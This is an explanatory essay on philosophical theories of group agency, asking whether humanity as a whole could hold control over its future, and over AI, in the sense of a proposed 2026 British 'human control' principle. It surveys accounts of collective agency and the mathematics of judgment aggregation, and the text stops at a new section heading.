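# Group agency and whether humanity can collectively hold control

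## The claim that humanity should stay in control

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, to hold goals and beliefs as a group and to act on them. Philosophers, lawyers and economists study it to answer questions such as whether a firm can be guilty of a crime or whether a parliament can intend anything. It also bears on the political claim, which people now make mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), that humanity should keep control of its own future. Only something that can decide and act can control anything. If humanity cannot, the claim either does not mean what it seems to mean or asks for something that does not exist yet.

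On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a version of the claim before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He said nations should rally behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he worried that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction, in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. Britain presides over the G20, the forum of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact", so far only a proposal, with four guardrails. First, AI should do "what we want", and "we" should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. Third,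 independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

### Who would hold the control

In the British statement, the holder of control changes from line to line. "Humans" retain control, "nations" draw the line, "elected governments serving the public" shape the future of AI, and an unspecified "we" wants things from AI and steps in. These different bodies can want different things. A government may want to keep a system that much of its public would rather switch off. The phrase "elected governments" excludes at least one G20 member, Saudi Arabia, which is an absolute monarchy. "Humans" is the weakest requirement, because it would be met even if the five directors of one company had complete command of the most powerful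 AI system in the world, an outcome that would appall nearly everyone who calls for human control.

A slogan can be politically useful even if its meaning is loose. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) describes this on a much smaller scale, in the communities forming around AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Worries about oversight arose as soon as these communities formed, and "human control" became the common term for them, but its practical meaning differed sharply with each community's role. Communities around software are very different from governments negotiating a compact, so the finding is suggestive at most. Still, it gives a reason to ask who gets to stop what whenever parties agree on the words.

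Someone who says that humanity is in control of its future might mean that each person has a fair amount of control over their own life, such as where to live, what work to do and whom to marry. Or they might mean that people together make the future what it is, because it results from what billions of them buy, build, believe and vote for, even though nobody coordinates the whole. Or they might mean that humanity decides what it wants, much as a committee does, and then brings it about.

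Suppose sixty people swim in the same lake on summer mornings. As a crowd, they have plenty of control over their own swimming, since each comes and goes at will. Over a few summers, they together wear a path through the reeds that nobody chose to make. The path starts to break down the bank, which all of them would like to keep. Each still takes the shortest way, because one walker more or less makes no visible difference, and eventually the bank is destroyed.

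The swimmers form a queue at the only ladder out of the water. A queue is more orderly than a crowd and gives everyone a turn, but if the ladder rots, the queue cannot decide to replace it, so some public-spirited swimmer has to. The sixty swimmers then set up a club with a list of members, a treasurer, a yearly meeting and a rule that the majority binds everyone. The club can resolve to save the bank, fence off the path and lay a boardwalk. If the boardwalk has sunk by the following spring, the members can vote to move it. They are the same people, perhaps with the same wishes, but they can now turn sixty wishes into one decision and correct it later.

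Humanity certainly produces collective results that nobody planned, as walkers wear a path across a field. It is much harder to say whether humanity is, or could become, a group that can make decisions and act on them, as a club can. The difference matters in practice. People could keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives while the world as a whole drifted into a state that none of them wanted. A body that firmly controlled the world's future could also leave individuals very little say over their own.

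### Agents, influence and control

An agent is a system, such as a person or a dog, that has goals and acts on its beliefs to achieve them. A group agent is a group organised so that the group itself is an agent. The swimming club arguably acts as one when it fences off the path because it wants to keep the bank and believes that feet are destroying it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a group needs to qualify. An unorganised group, like the swimmers before they founded the club, has no shared way of forming one consistent set of goals and beliefs.

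People can also act together without forming an organization. Four swimmers who carry a stranded rowing boat up the bank have a joint intention, which is an intention several people share to do something together. But once the boat is up, no group remains that could look after it the following week. Willing cooperation alone may therefore not create a group that can hold control over time.

Influence means making a causal difference to an outcome, in any direction. Control is influence that reliably moves an outcome towards what its holder seeks. The swimmers had great influence over the bank and, until they organised, no control over it as a group: they destroyed the thing they all wanted to keep. (What control requires when very many people share it is a further dispute.)

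In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does, and someone who wins a fair lottery doesn't control the draw, because luck is not reliable. A holder of control must also be able to revise its goals and keep the aims of its parts roughly in line with its own. It must repeatedly sense what is going on, decide and intervene, with enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. They allow that even a research community without a leader may meet these requirements, as may "Nicolas Bourbaki", the collective of mathematicians who began publishing under that name in the 1930s.

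They also distinguish control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, such as a steady supply of food. Writers on AI often confuse the two. Burnham's principle is about control over the systems. A company might keep its own AI perfectly obedient while the combined effects of everyone's obedient AI led to an outcome nobody had chosen. So even complete success in supervising machines would not show that humanity was in control of its future.

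Three candidates for holding control recur in these debates, and the better organised ones include fewer people. A company has a board, a chief executive, accounts, and the power to hire and dismiss, and the leading AI companies directly operate the systems. Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, before his statement. A state has a legislature, courts and police, and can make companies obey it, but it acts for only one population. Humanity includes everyone with a stake, but it has, as Chin and colleagues put it, "no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives" and no control loop that anyone designed.

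Chin and colleagues still hold that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" through history, with goals that emerge as billions of people interact through culture, markets and the spread of ideas. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which counts a group's inability to come together and choose goals as one way of losing control completely. Goals that merely emerge look more like a by-product of individual actions than a group's decision. Their better examples, the United Nations' development goals, climate treaties and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, were deliberate. But states made those decisions, and crediting them to humanity requires a further argument.

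### The city as a single person

Lawyers in fourteenth-century Italy faced a related puzzle. Roman law, the core of their training, named the Emperor as ruler of the whole world. In practice, the cities of northern and central Italy had stopped recognising any superior and governed themselves through officials elected for short terms. Bartolus of Sassoferrato (1313–1357), the most influential jurist of the age, summed up their position in the maxim *civitas sibi princeps*, "the city is its own emperor". *From Empire to State Jurisdiction* (2019) recounts that he held that a city's highest court could give final judgment, and that the city could levy taxes, take property without an owner, and make laws without the consent of any superior.

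Historians have usually read Bartolus as letting law give way to fact, so that the cities did not have to obey the Emperor because in practice they did not. The 2019 article disputes this and argues that Bartolus had a legal basis for his view, in which Roman law is a standing body of rules, separate from the Emperor's person, under which a city can claim its powers. On the usual reading, any body seeking control becomes self-governing by acting as though it already were, whereas on the newer reading it needs rules for governing itself, and those rules can also limit it.

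A city's inhabitants were always dying and moving away, which raised the question of what "the city" was. Bartolus compared such bodies to a river, which stays the same while its water constantly changes. He and his pupil Baldus de Ubaldis treated the free city as a corporation, a single person in law that outlives its members. Canning (1983), in *Ideas of the State in Thirteenth and Fourteenth-Century Commentators*, finds fully developed concepts of the state in both jurists, but warns that these were not the modern concept. The medieval texts he cites already contain both sides of a long argument. One commentator wrote that a corporation is nothing but the individual people in it, while Thomas Aquinas wrote that in civil matters people regard a whole community as if it were one man.

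In 1651, Thomas Hobbes argued that a group's unity comes from its representative. On his account, a multitude becomes one person only when every member authorises the same man or assembly to act for all of them, and an assembly reduces many wills to one by majority vote. In 1762, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued instead that a people can transfer its power but never its will, and that the sovereign is a collective being that can be represented only by itself. He added that no society could exist unless its members' interests had something in common.

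Hobbes and Rousseau each had a particular people in mind, with members and borders, and their tests are hard for the whole species to meet. Hobbes's test requires a man or assembly that every human being has authorised, and none exists. Rousseau would not accept such an assembly as a substitute for the people's own will, and would first ask what interest eight billion people share.

### Whether there was any control to lose

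In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) argues that the worry about losing control is mistaken: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd", but gives no argument for this beyond the number of people.

Lee calls the belief that technology products result from deliberate, top-down design "digital creationism". He prefers an account from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Badly made boats sink and builders copy the ones that come back, so the sea determines the design. Lee thinks software engineers supply the mutations, while their tools, their users and the surrounding culture do the selecting, so teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did. He treats privacy law as a symptom of digital creationism, because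 legislators targeted the conduct of companies and the result was small print and pop-ups.

If this is right, it counts against companies and states as much as against humanity, since none of them would be designing what they appear to design. But Lee does not carry the argument through, because he ends by saying that incentives and penalties can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Someone who can reliably nudge a supertanker where they want it to go controls it. Chin and colleagues reply similarly to other sceptics, who would replace control with "attunement" to complex systems. They argue that the mechanisms are nearly the same and that the disagreement is largely about framing. In the later *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee leaves room for degrees of control, asking to what extent humans control the development of technology and giving a chaotic evolutionary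 process a major role in it.

The claim that humanity should "retain" control or "stay" in control presupposes that humanity already has it. Individuals, companies and states plainly have some control, and could lose it to AI or to one another. But humanity as one body may never have had any. If so, anyone who wants it to be in control has to argue for building something new.

### What could count as evidence

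Philosophers can work out what a group would need in order to have goals of its own, and what it would take for many people with tiny shares of influence to control a result. They can also expose confusions, but argument alone cannot establish that any actual group meets the conditions. Voting theorists have proved that no voting rule can meet certain reasonable demands all at once, whether the group has sixty members or eight billion, although how often these demands conflict in practice depends on what people want. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give a small group a shared loss to avoid and change one condition at a time. The stakes are usually modest sums of money, so it is hard to generalize from the results to the wider world.

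Companies and states have the real stakes and long histories that laboratory experiments lack, but nobody can rerun them. Surveys can show whether people in different countries want compatible things, and citizen assemblies can show what a cross-section of them concludes after hearing evidence and discussing it, but people who want the same thing may still be unable to achieve it together. Worldwide decisions that governments have already made are the closest examples of humanity exercising collective control, but there are few of them, and those that worked may have been the easy ones.

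## What makes a group an agent

Many things behave as though they want something. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, and a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees. Philosophers had to define the minimum requirements for being an agent before they could judge whether a company or a species can want anything.

The account that most of the field now argues with requires very little of an agent. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how things should be, and a capacity to act on both. List accepts that a thermostat qualifies, since it registers the temperature, stores a target and switches the heating on or off, but puts it near the bottom of a long scale of agents. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, is slightly stricter and requires an agent to pursue its goal across widely differing circumstances.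 A sunflower fails this test because it copes with only one kind of change. Pettit's simplest agent is a robot that finds bottles and glasses lying on a table and stands them up, whatever their size, shape and position.

These conditions apply whatever the agent is made of. If the treasurer's report does for a club what eyesight does for a person, the club can have beliefs in the same sense as the person. List and Pettit concluded in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, distinct from their members.

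### What organisation adds

Pettit describes some strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can reach the child alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. They have acted together, and each of them meant to. But nothing about the way the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what those individuals would have thought of. A lifeguard service, by contrast, has what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans", because it has someone in charge and a procedure for choosing between a raft and a rope.

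Peter French had made a similar point about companies in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, which is roughly a chart of who may decide what, together with rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. A clerk's order for fifty lorries is the company's act if the board has approved the purchase under company policy, but only the clerk's act if the clerk placed it on a whim. Pettit treats this structure as broadly the same as the organisation that he and List require.

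A group can have a decision structure and still fail to be an agent, because its decisions may be incoherent. List and Pettit therefore add standards of rationality. A group's attitudes must be consistent with one another and must generally fit the facts, and someone must be able to act on them for the group. Consistency is hard to achieve because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent (the discursive dilemma). To avoid this, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. This is List and Pettit's main reason for thinking that a group's mind is more than the sum of its members' opinions.

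### Pettit's five elements

In the 2023 article, Pettit separates five elements of group agency. Flexibility is the one that the people on the beach lack.

The members of a human group agent must also acquiesce in it, which means going along with it knowingly. Ants and bees form colonies that behave much like a single animal, but each insect plays its part mechanically. Pettit denies that people could form a group agent that way, because people regard whatever they contribute to a group as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible. Members need not acquiesce gladly, or even have a decent alternative. A climber who foresees the danger to his health and climbs anyway puts his health at risk intentionally, in a weak sense, though he regrets the risk. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation intentionally helps to sustain the company in the same weak sense.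 The requirement has to be this weak for states to meet it, since few citizens ever chose their state.

Pettit's reason for ruling out a human hive is not quite strong enough. A shopper can be responsible for every purchase without knowing how it affects prices on another continent, so markets may coordinate people without their knowledge even while each of them acts responsibly. If goals can emerge from billions of such dealings, as Chin and colleagues suggest, then perhaps humanity is an agent in the way a beehive is. But a bee colony reliably survives changes of nest site and food shortages, and it is hard to name any goal that humanity's unplanned dealings serve as reliably.

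The members also need something to acquiesce in, which Pettit calls a voice. The simplest voice, taken from Hobbes, is a single spokesperson whose word settles what the group seeks and thinks. The group has no goals until the spokesperson announces them and the members go along. Pettit warns that this arrangement may produce only an individual with many helpers, not a group agent. If eight billion people obeyed a single ruler, that ruler would control the world, and it would be misleading to say that humanity did.

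Most groups therefore construct a voice by starting from their members' votes and correcting the result. Suppose the swimming club votes to build a boardwalk, agrees that this means higher fees, and then votes against higher fees. Under the procedure Pettit recommends as the easiest, the members check each new vote against the earlier ones, identify the smallest set of votes that conflict, and discuss which to give up. If they can't agree, the club has failed as an agent and may have to dissolve. If they agree, the club will hold at least one position that a majority originally voted against. Its voice is then partly independent of its members' voices, but they still control it because they decide which vote to drop.

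The last element is the capacity to make and keep commitments. A friend who says he intends to help you move house on Saturday and then doesn't come can say that he misjudged his own intentions or that he later changed his mind. An organised group cannot say it misjudged its intentions, because its spokesperson's statement is what gave it the intention. It can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind by pledging to stick to the plan, and will often find this worthwhile because others will then rely on it. Pettit thinks that any group with the other elements will also have this capacity. Companies use it when they sign contracts, and states when they sign treaties. The Manchester Compact that Burnham proposes would be a set of such pledges among states.

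### A stricter test

Carol Rovane requires more of a group agent than a procedure that repairs inconsistent votes. In *The Bounds of Agency*, she holds that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, that is, to making everything in one point of view fit together. Several human beings can make up one such person, and one human being can contain more than one. According to *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane 2014), an agent with this commitment tries to do what is best in light of everything it thinks. It must at least remove its contradictions, identify its options and work out what its thoughts together imply.

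Rovane argues that voting cannot do this. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, which will lead them to disagree on the next question. Her example is her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to set its doctoral requirements. Some members wanted two foreign languages and some wanted one; others wanted serious logic or comprehensive examinations. Rovane herself wanted only the dissertation. If they had voted on whole packages of requirements, the winning package might have been coherent, but a student who asked why it was best could have learned only that a majority had preferred it, for assorted reasons. Instead, the members pooled every consideration that any of them thought relevant, including some that individual members would have ignored if they were choosing alone, and tried to work out what all the considerations together supported.

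Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, pushed them towards the same method. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams apart for security, but Oppenheimer insisted that they talk to one another and told them not to come to joint meetings with conclusions to defend. According to Rovane, the resulting group had a point of view that belonged to none of its members, since no scientist knew or accepted everything that went into it. The example is persuasive, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The army had already given the scientists their goal, and most of their disagreements had a right answer that they could find by calculation or testing. People deciding what they want the future to be like would have neither advantage.

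Rovane offers her account as a standard. The further a group is from it, the weaker the grounds for calling the group an agent. She does not present it as a realistic model of most political decisions, or of decisions in any very large group. She also points out that a unanimous group may have hardly any point of view separate from its members'. Rousseau, as she reads him, and the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls imagined citizens who each reason alone and all reach the same conclusion, so any one of them could stand in for the rest. Similarly, if every human being privately concluded that AI must never escape human control, they would all agree but would not yet be a group with a way of deciding what to do next.

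### Acting together without a group agent

Some of the best-known work on collective action describes people who do things together without creating any further agent. Margaret Gilbert's standard case is two people out for a walk. Once each has shown the other a readiness to walk together, they are jointly committed, and if one wanders off without a word, the other has a right to complain. Shussett (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency*, reports Gilbert's view that the two "join forces" to create a plural subject, which acts as one. But Gilbert disavows any entity above the individuals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, talk of a plural subject is arguably best understood as a claim about what the participants owe one another.

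Michael Bratman builds joint intention out of the plans of individuals. In the case of the four swimmers with the rowing boat, each intends that the four of them carry it up the bank. Each also intends that they do so through the intentions of the other three, so that the intentions interlock and nobody is simply dragging the others along. Their detailed plans must mesh, which they won't if two people are heading for the boathouse and two for the car park. All of this is common knowledge among them, and as they walk, each adjusts to the others' steps. Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the ordinary human capacity for planning, with a few additions, is enough to explain such cases. As Ludwig points out in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, the conditions are meant to be sufficient rather than necessary, so people might share an intention in other ways.

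Bratman deliberately limits *Shared Agency* (2014) mainly to small groups of adults whose membership stays the same and in which nobody has authority over anybody else. That excludes every company and every state. It also leaves out people who do the work but don't care about the goal, who are common in large organisations. Shapiro observes in *Massively Shared Agency* (2014) that alienation and very large joint ventures usually go together. For example, a judge who takes the job only for the salary does not intend the legal system to flourish, and so does not fit a theory in which everyone intends the joint result.

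Scott Shapiro's solution is authority. People can set up a hierarchy to achieve a goal that they could not achieve, or not achieve as well, without one. Those lower down then need only follow instructions, for whatever reasons they have. Bratman later suggested, similarly, that alienated officials still belong to an institution if people who do care about it arranged their private reasons for cooperating, such as a salary.

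On Shapiro's account, a large venture can survive even if many of its participants are indifferent, but it needs a structure that connects them to the people who care. This matters for humanity because critics often object that people are too divided or too indifferent to pursue anything together.

### Whether groups are only people

Some philosophers think that talk of group agents is, at best, a way of talking about individuals. Kirk Ludwig has developed this view in the most detail. According to Bratman's review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), Ludwig takes the sentence "The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional" to mean that there was an event, a ruling to that effect, and that its only agents were the members of the court in 1896. On this reading, the Court itself is not an additional agent. People become members through rules that enough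 of the population accepts.

The analysis has trouble with its own example, because Justice Harlan dissented from that ruling and Justice Brewer took no part in it. Ludwig could answer that both had accepted the court's rules and so contributed to whatever those rules produced. That may be right, but it makes the analysis depend mostly on the rules and very little on what the individual judges thought or wanted. Bratman finds other odd results. Ludwig takes the members of a company to be its shareholders, so a chief executive who owns no shares is not among the agents when the company acts. And since members must accept their roles in a fairly strong sense, a judge who works only for the salary is not a member of the state.

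Ludwig's case for denying that there are any group agents also rests on the premise that an agent must have a rich web of attitudes that support one another, whereas the mind of a committee "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". List and Pettit would dispute this description of committees, since a group that repairs its own inconsistencies has to keep a web of attitudes in order. Bratman instead questions the premise, suggesting that human agents may need a rich web while other kinds of agent do not. One could then accept everything Ludwig says about how individuals produce the actions of institutions, and still conclude that institutions are agents and that this is what their agency consists in.

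Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, makes a different objection, using a committee of three that must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post. All three agree that tenure requires both good research and good teaching. The first member thinks the candidate is good at both, the second thinks only the research is good, and the third thinks only the teaching is. If the committee votes on research and teaching separately and lets those results settle the tenure decision, honest votes produce a majority in favour on each, and the candidate gets tenure even though two of the three members oppose it. List and Pettit would see this as the group making up its own mind. But if the two opposed members care mostly about the outcome, each will vote "no" on both qualities, and the candidate will be turned down, as in a direct vote on tenure. If they care mostly about the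 reasons, the candidate gets tenure under either rule. Moen concludes that the members' priorities decide the matter and that the supposed mind of the group plays no part.

The result depends on each member knowing how the others will vote, which is plausible for three colleagues but much less so for a parliament with a secret ballot. The committee also ends up on record as believing that the candidate is bad at research and bad at teaching, although a majority rejects the first claim and a different majority rejects the second. Moen takes this as evidence that one cannot understand the committee without looking at its members, and that seems correct. But the two dissenters can manipulate the committee only because its rule turns their votes into a decision that binds everyone.

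Defenders of group agents also reply that the same group attitude can rest on many different patterns of individual attitudes. Nine judges can give a majority "yes" to a single question in 256 ways, counting only who votes for and who against, and in far more if one counts their reasons. Officials who must obey the ruling will obey it whichever pattern lies behind it, so to explain what they do, one needs to know only how the court ruled. Groups whose members have identical attitudes can also reach different decisions if they use different procedures, as Moen acknowledges in setting out the view he opposes. A list of the members' opinions therefore does not determine what the group thinks.

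These replies don't show that group agency is anything over and above a group's members. Many different arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature, and temperature is real, but it is nothing over and above the molecules. Group agency may well be similar, and that would be enough for the question of control. Even someone who agrees with Ludwig about what exists must still explain why a company can notice that a plan is failing and change it while a crowd cannot, and will have to cite the same rules, roles and procedures that List and Pettit do.

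### Consciousness and figures of speech

A group doesn't have to feel anything to meet List's three conditions for agency, which even a thermostat meets. People who doubt that a company has feelings can therefore still accept that it is an agent. Agency in this sense depends on what a system does with information, and a company that raises its prices because it expects a shortage is using information to pursue a goal, whether or not it has any experiences. Moen notes that List and Pettit have both argued that group agents are conscious, because they must be aware of their own attitudes to keep them consistent. But a club has that kind of awareness if its secretary checks each motion against the minutes, and it doesn't follow that the club could be in pain.

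The way people talk about a group is also weak evidence that it is an agent. The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that ascribing a state of mind to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. When someone says that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no way of deciding anything, but denies that this is true of firms. Grammar does not mark the difference. "We painted the house" and "we damaged the environment" have the same form, but the first normally describes people carrying out a shared plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy indicates that it is an open question whether the second describes joint action at all.

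People can also have a motive for seeing an agent where there is none. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, yet the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. People naturally want to blame the company itself. List favours doing so, but notes that wanting someone to blame cannot show that the company is fit to be blamed.

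List argues that if the best scientific explanations of what certain groups do must treat them as agents, that is some reason to think they are agents. Economists model firms as pursuing profit based on beliefs about the market, and game theorists modelled the Cold War as a contest between two players. The weak point is the claim that the explanations must treat groups this way. Economists also model a whole population's spending as though one representative consumer did it all, and nobody infers that this consumer exists. A model of a group as an agent is more credible if the group visibly has the decision-making structure that the model assumes, such as a cabinet that receives intelligence reports and gives orders.

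### Four cases

Christian List names courts, firms and states as group agents. Most of the other verdicts in the table come from applying each philosopher's test to the case.

| Account | Three-member court | Company | State | Humanity today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit: consistent goals and beliefs, acted on | Yes, within its cases | Yes | Yes, with lapses | No |
| Pettit: the five elements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No common voice |
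| French: internal decision structure | Yes | Yes, the original case | Yes, by extension | None |
| Rovane: reasoning from one group point of view | If the judges pool their reasons | Perhaps its board | Doubtful | No |
| Gilbert: joint commitment | Yes | Among close colleagues | Doubtful | No |
| Bratman, extended by Shapiro: interlocking plans, plus authority | Yes | Yes, through authority | Yes, through authority | Only in parts |
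| Ludwig: only members act | The judges | The shareholders | Those who accept membership | Individuals |

The court is the easiest case because it is small. Three judges can easily meet Bratman's conditions, and they can reason together as Rovane requires if they are willing. But the court is a narrow agent, since it has to wait for someone to bring a dispute. A company acts on a wider range of matters and can set itself new aims, but only part of it deliberates, and many of the people it depends on would leave for better pay.

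The accounts disagree most about the state. Pettit readily counts it as a group agent because it has a government that speaks for it, citizens who mostly go along, and treaties it can keep or break. The state looks much less unified by Rovane's standard, because a coalition may pass a budget that no single line of reasoning supports. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a state can be enough of an agent to sign a treaty and still be a poor one that loses track of its reasons for signing or acts against its own aims.

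The accounts start from very different places, but they all imply that humanity is not a group agent. Nobody has authorised a voice for humanity, so its members have nothing to acquiesce in. No procedure checks one worldwide decision against the last. Humanity also fails List's test from science, because it is hard to think of an explanation in economics or international relations that needs to count humanity as an agent. Bratman's and Shapiro's accounts apply to joint ventures that cross many borders, such as a vaccination campaign, but each venture has its own participants and chain of authority, and none includes everyone. Pettit asks what the people on the beach would do if circumstances changed. The only way to answer that question about humanity is to predict what various states, companies and individuals would do.

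None of the accounts sets an upper limit on a group's size. Shussett reports that size makes the conditions harder to meet, but that a group's potential to be an agent depends less on its size than on how it is structured and how it works. Lee's case against collective control rests entirely on humanity's numbers, which are therefore only an obstacle. Humanity does not qualify as an agent at present because it lacks the organisation.

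## What the mathematics shows about combining many views into one

The simplest way to give a group its own views is to vote on each question and treat the majority's answer as the group's. For a single yes-or-no question, this is hard to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that gives a result for every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, favours neither answer in advance and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But a group that acts over time has to answer many questions, and its answers to some limit what it can consistently say about others.

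### Three judges and a contract

A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. He owes them only if a valid contract was in place (*p*) and what he did would breach a contract of that kind (*q*). Finding him liable therefore means accepting "*p* and *q*".

| | *p*: valid contract? | *q*: breach? | *p* and *q*: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
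| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges are each consistent, but by majority vote they hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it and that he is not liable. Two judges accept *p* and two accept *q*, but only Judge 3 accepts both. This is the discursive dilemma, and Moen's tenure committee faces it too. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts in the 1980s. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) asked whether some other voting rule could avoid it.

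Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the denial of "*p* and *q*". They assume that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts either a proposition or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what they accept). They require the group's judgments to meet the same standards, and they place three conditions on the rule that produces them.

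The first condition, universal domain, requires the rule to work for every possible combination of such judgments. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who holds which views, so if two judges swapped opinions, the court's rulings would stay the same. Systematicity means that the group's answer on any proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

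The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. In the court, *p*, *q* and "not both" each have two supporters, with Judges 1 and 2 supporting "not both". If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of "not both", which is "*p* and *q*". That implies *p*, which the court did not accept.

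The proof extends to a bigger court if judges are added in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter for *p*, one for *q* and one for "not both", so in a court of 101 judges each proposition would have 51 supporters. If the number of members is even, half can accept "*p* and *q*" while the other half accept "not both", and the rule must then treat a proposition and its denial alike.

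The proof does not rely on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds, or even to one that adopts a minority's view. The size of the group makes no difference either.

### Ways out and what they cost

Systematicity is the most demanding of the three conditions, as List and Pettit acknowledge, and many courts and committees give it up by treating some questions as more basic than others. If the judges vote only on *p* and *q* and derive the verdict from the results, they find the defendant liable. This keeps the court consistent, but the same method can lead a group to a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.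 Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so if the workers vote on the premises, the company will give up the pay rise anyway.

The members must also agree on which questions are basic. One worker may reason from the danger to a view on the pay cut, while another starts out certain that the pay cut is wrong and concludes that one of the premises must be false.

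If the judges instead vote only on liability, the defendant goes free, as two of the three think he should. But the court then cannot give a reason for its ruling, because one majority thinks the contract was valid and a different majority thinks he breached it. Later litigants learn nothing from the ruling, even if they are arguing about the same form of contract. A group that votes only on conclusions gives up completeness, and with it much of its ability to follow a consistent policy.

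Another method is to take the questions in a fixed order, voting on each one unless the earlier answers already settle it. The group can then never contradict itself, but the order can determine the result. Here is what the same three judges would decide, with the same opinions, under three different orders:

| Order of questions | What the court holds |
|---|---|
| *p*, then *q*, then liability | Valid contract, breach, liable |
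| *p*, then liability, then *q* | Valid contract, not liable, therefore no breach |
| *q*, then liability, then *p* | Breach, not liable, therefore no valid contract |

Whoever sets the order of the votes could therefore choose the verdict. Often nobody sets it deliberately. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes on other spending in September, its earlier decisions commit it to cuts unless it is willing to borrow. If the party had voted on other spending first, it might have ended up with a different programme.

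A group can also require well over half its members to support a view before adopting it. The share required depends on how its questions are connected. Call a set of propositions a minimal contradiction if they cannot all be true together but dropping any one would make the rest consistent. In the court, *p*, *q* and "not both" form a minimal contradiction of three. If the largest minimal contradiction on the agenda contains *k* propositions, the required share is more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members.

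Now imagine that the group nevertheless accepted all *k* propositions in such a contradiction. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members would reject each one. Even if no member rejected more than one, the people who rejected something would come to less than *k* × 1/*k*, which is less than the whole group. So at least one member would accept all *k* propositions and contradict themselves, although every member is supposed to be consistent. The group therefore cannot accept them all. (Smaller contradictions need a lower threshold, so they cause no trouble.)

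When *k* is three, the threshold is more than two thirds. List and Pettit state the result with *k* as the number of questions on the agenda. Their version is safe but often much stricter than necessary, since a parliament with a hundred questions on its agenda would need majorities of more than 99 per cent. If the questions are unrelated, the largest minimal contradiction is just a proposition and its denial, so *k* is two and ordinary majorities are enough.

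Requiring more than two thirds support can leave a group undecided. Two judges out of three are not *more* than two thirds, so the court would reach no view on the contract, the breach or the damages. In a court of ten, seven judges might accept *p* and seven accept *q* while only four accept both. The court would then hold both premises but have no view on the conclusion, unless another rule required it to accept whatever follows from its other views. List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only on broad agreement may end up in "a state of suspended animation". Events continue while the group is undecided, so this kind of rule favours whoever is content with the way things are going.

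Or the group can give up anonymity and let one person or a small board decide. Company directors often have this role, usually with limits, since shareholders can revolt. The group could limit this power to cases in which the votes conflict and provide a right of appeal, but the members' votes would not settle those cases.

That leaves Pettit's procedure, in which members take a straw vote and, if the results conflict, discuss which one to give up. Unlike a mechanical rule, this lets people respond to one another's reasons, but it works only if someone is willing to change their mind. In the court, Judge 1 would give up the finding of breach, Judge 2 the finding of a valid contract, and Judge 3 the finding that the defendant is not liable, because each wants to drop the one result they voted against. If no judge changes their mind, each of the three options has one vote, and voting again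 may not settle the matter.

### When majorities go round in circles

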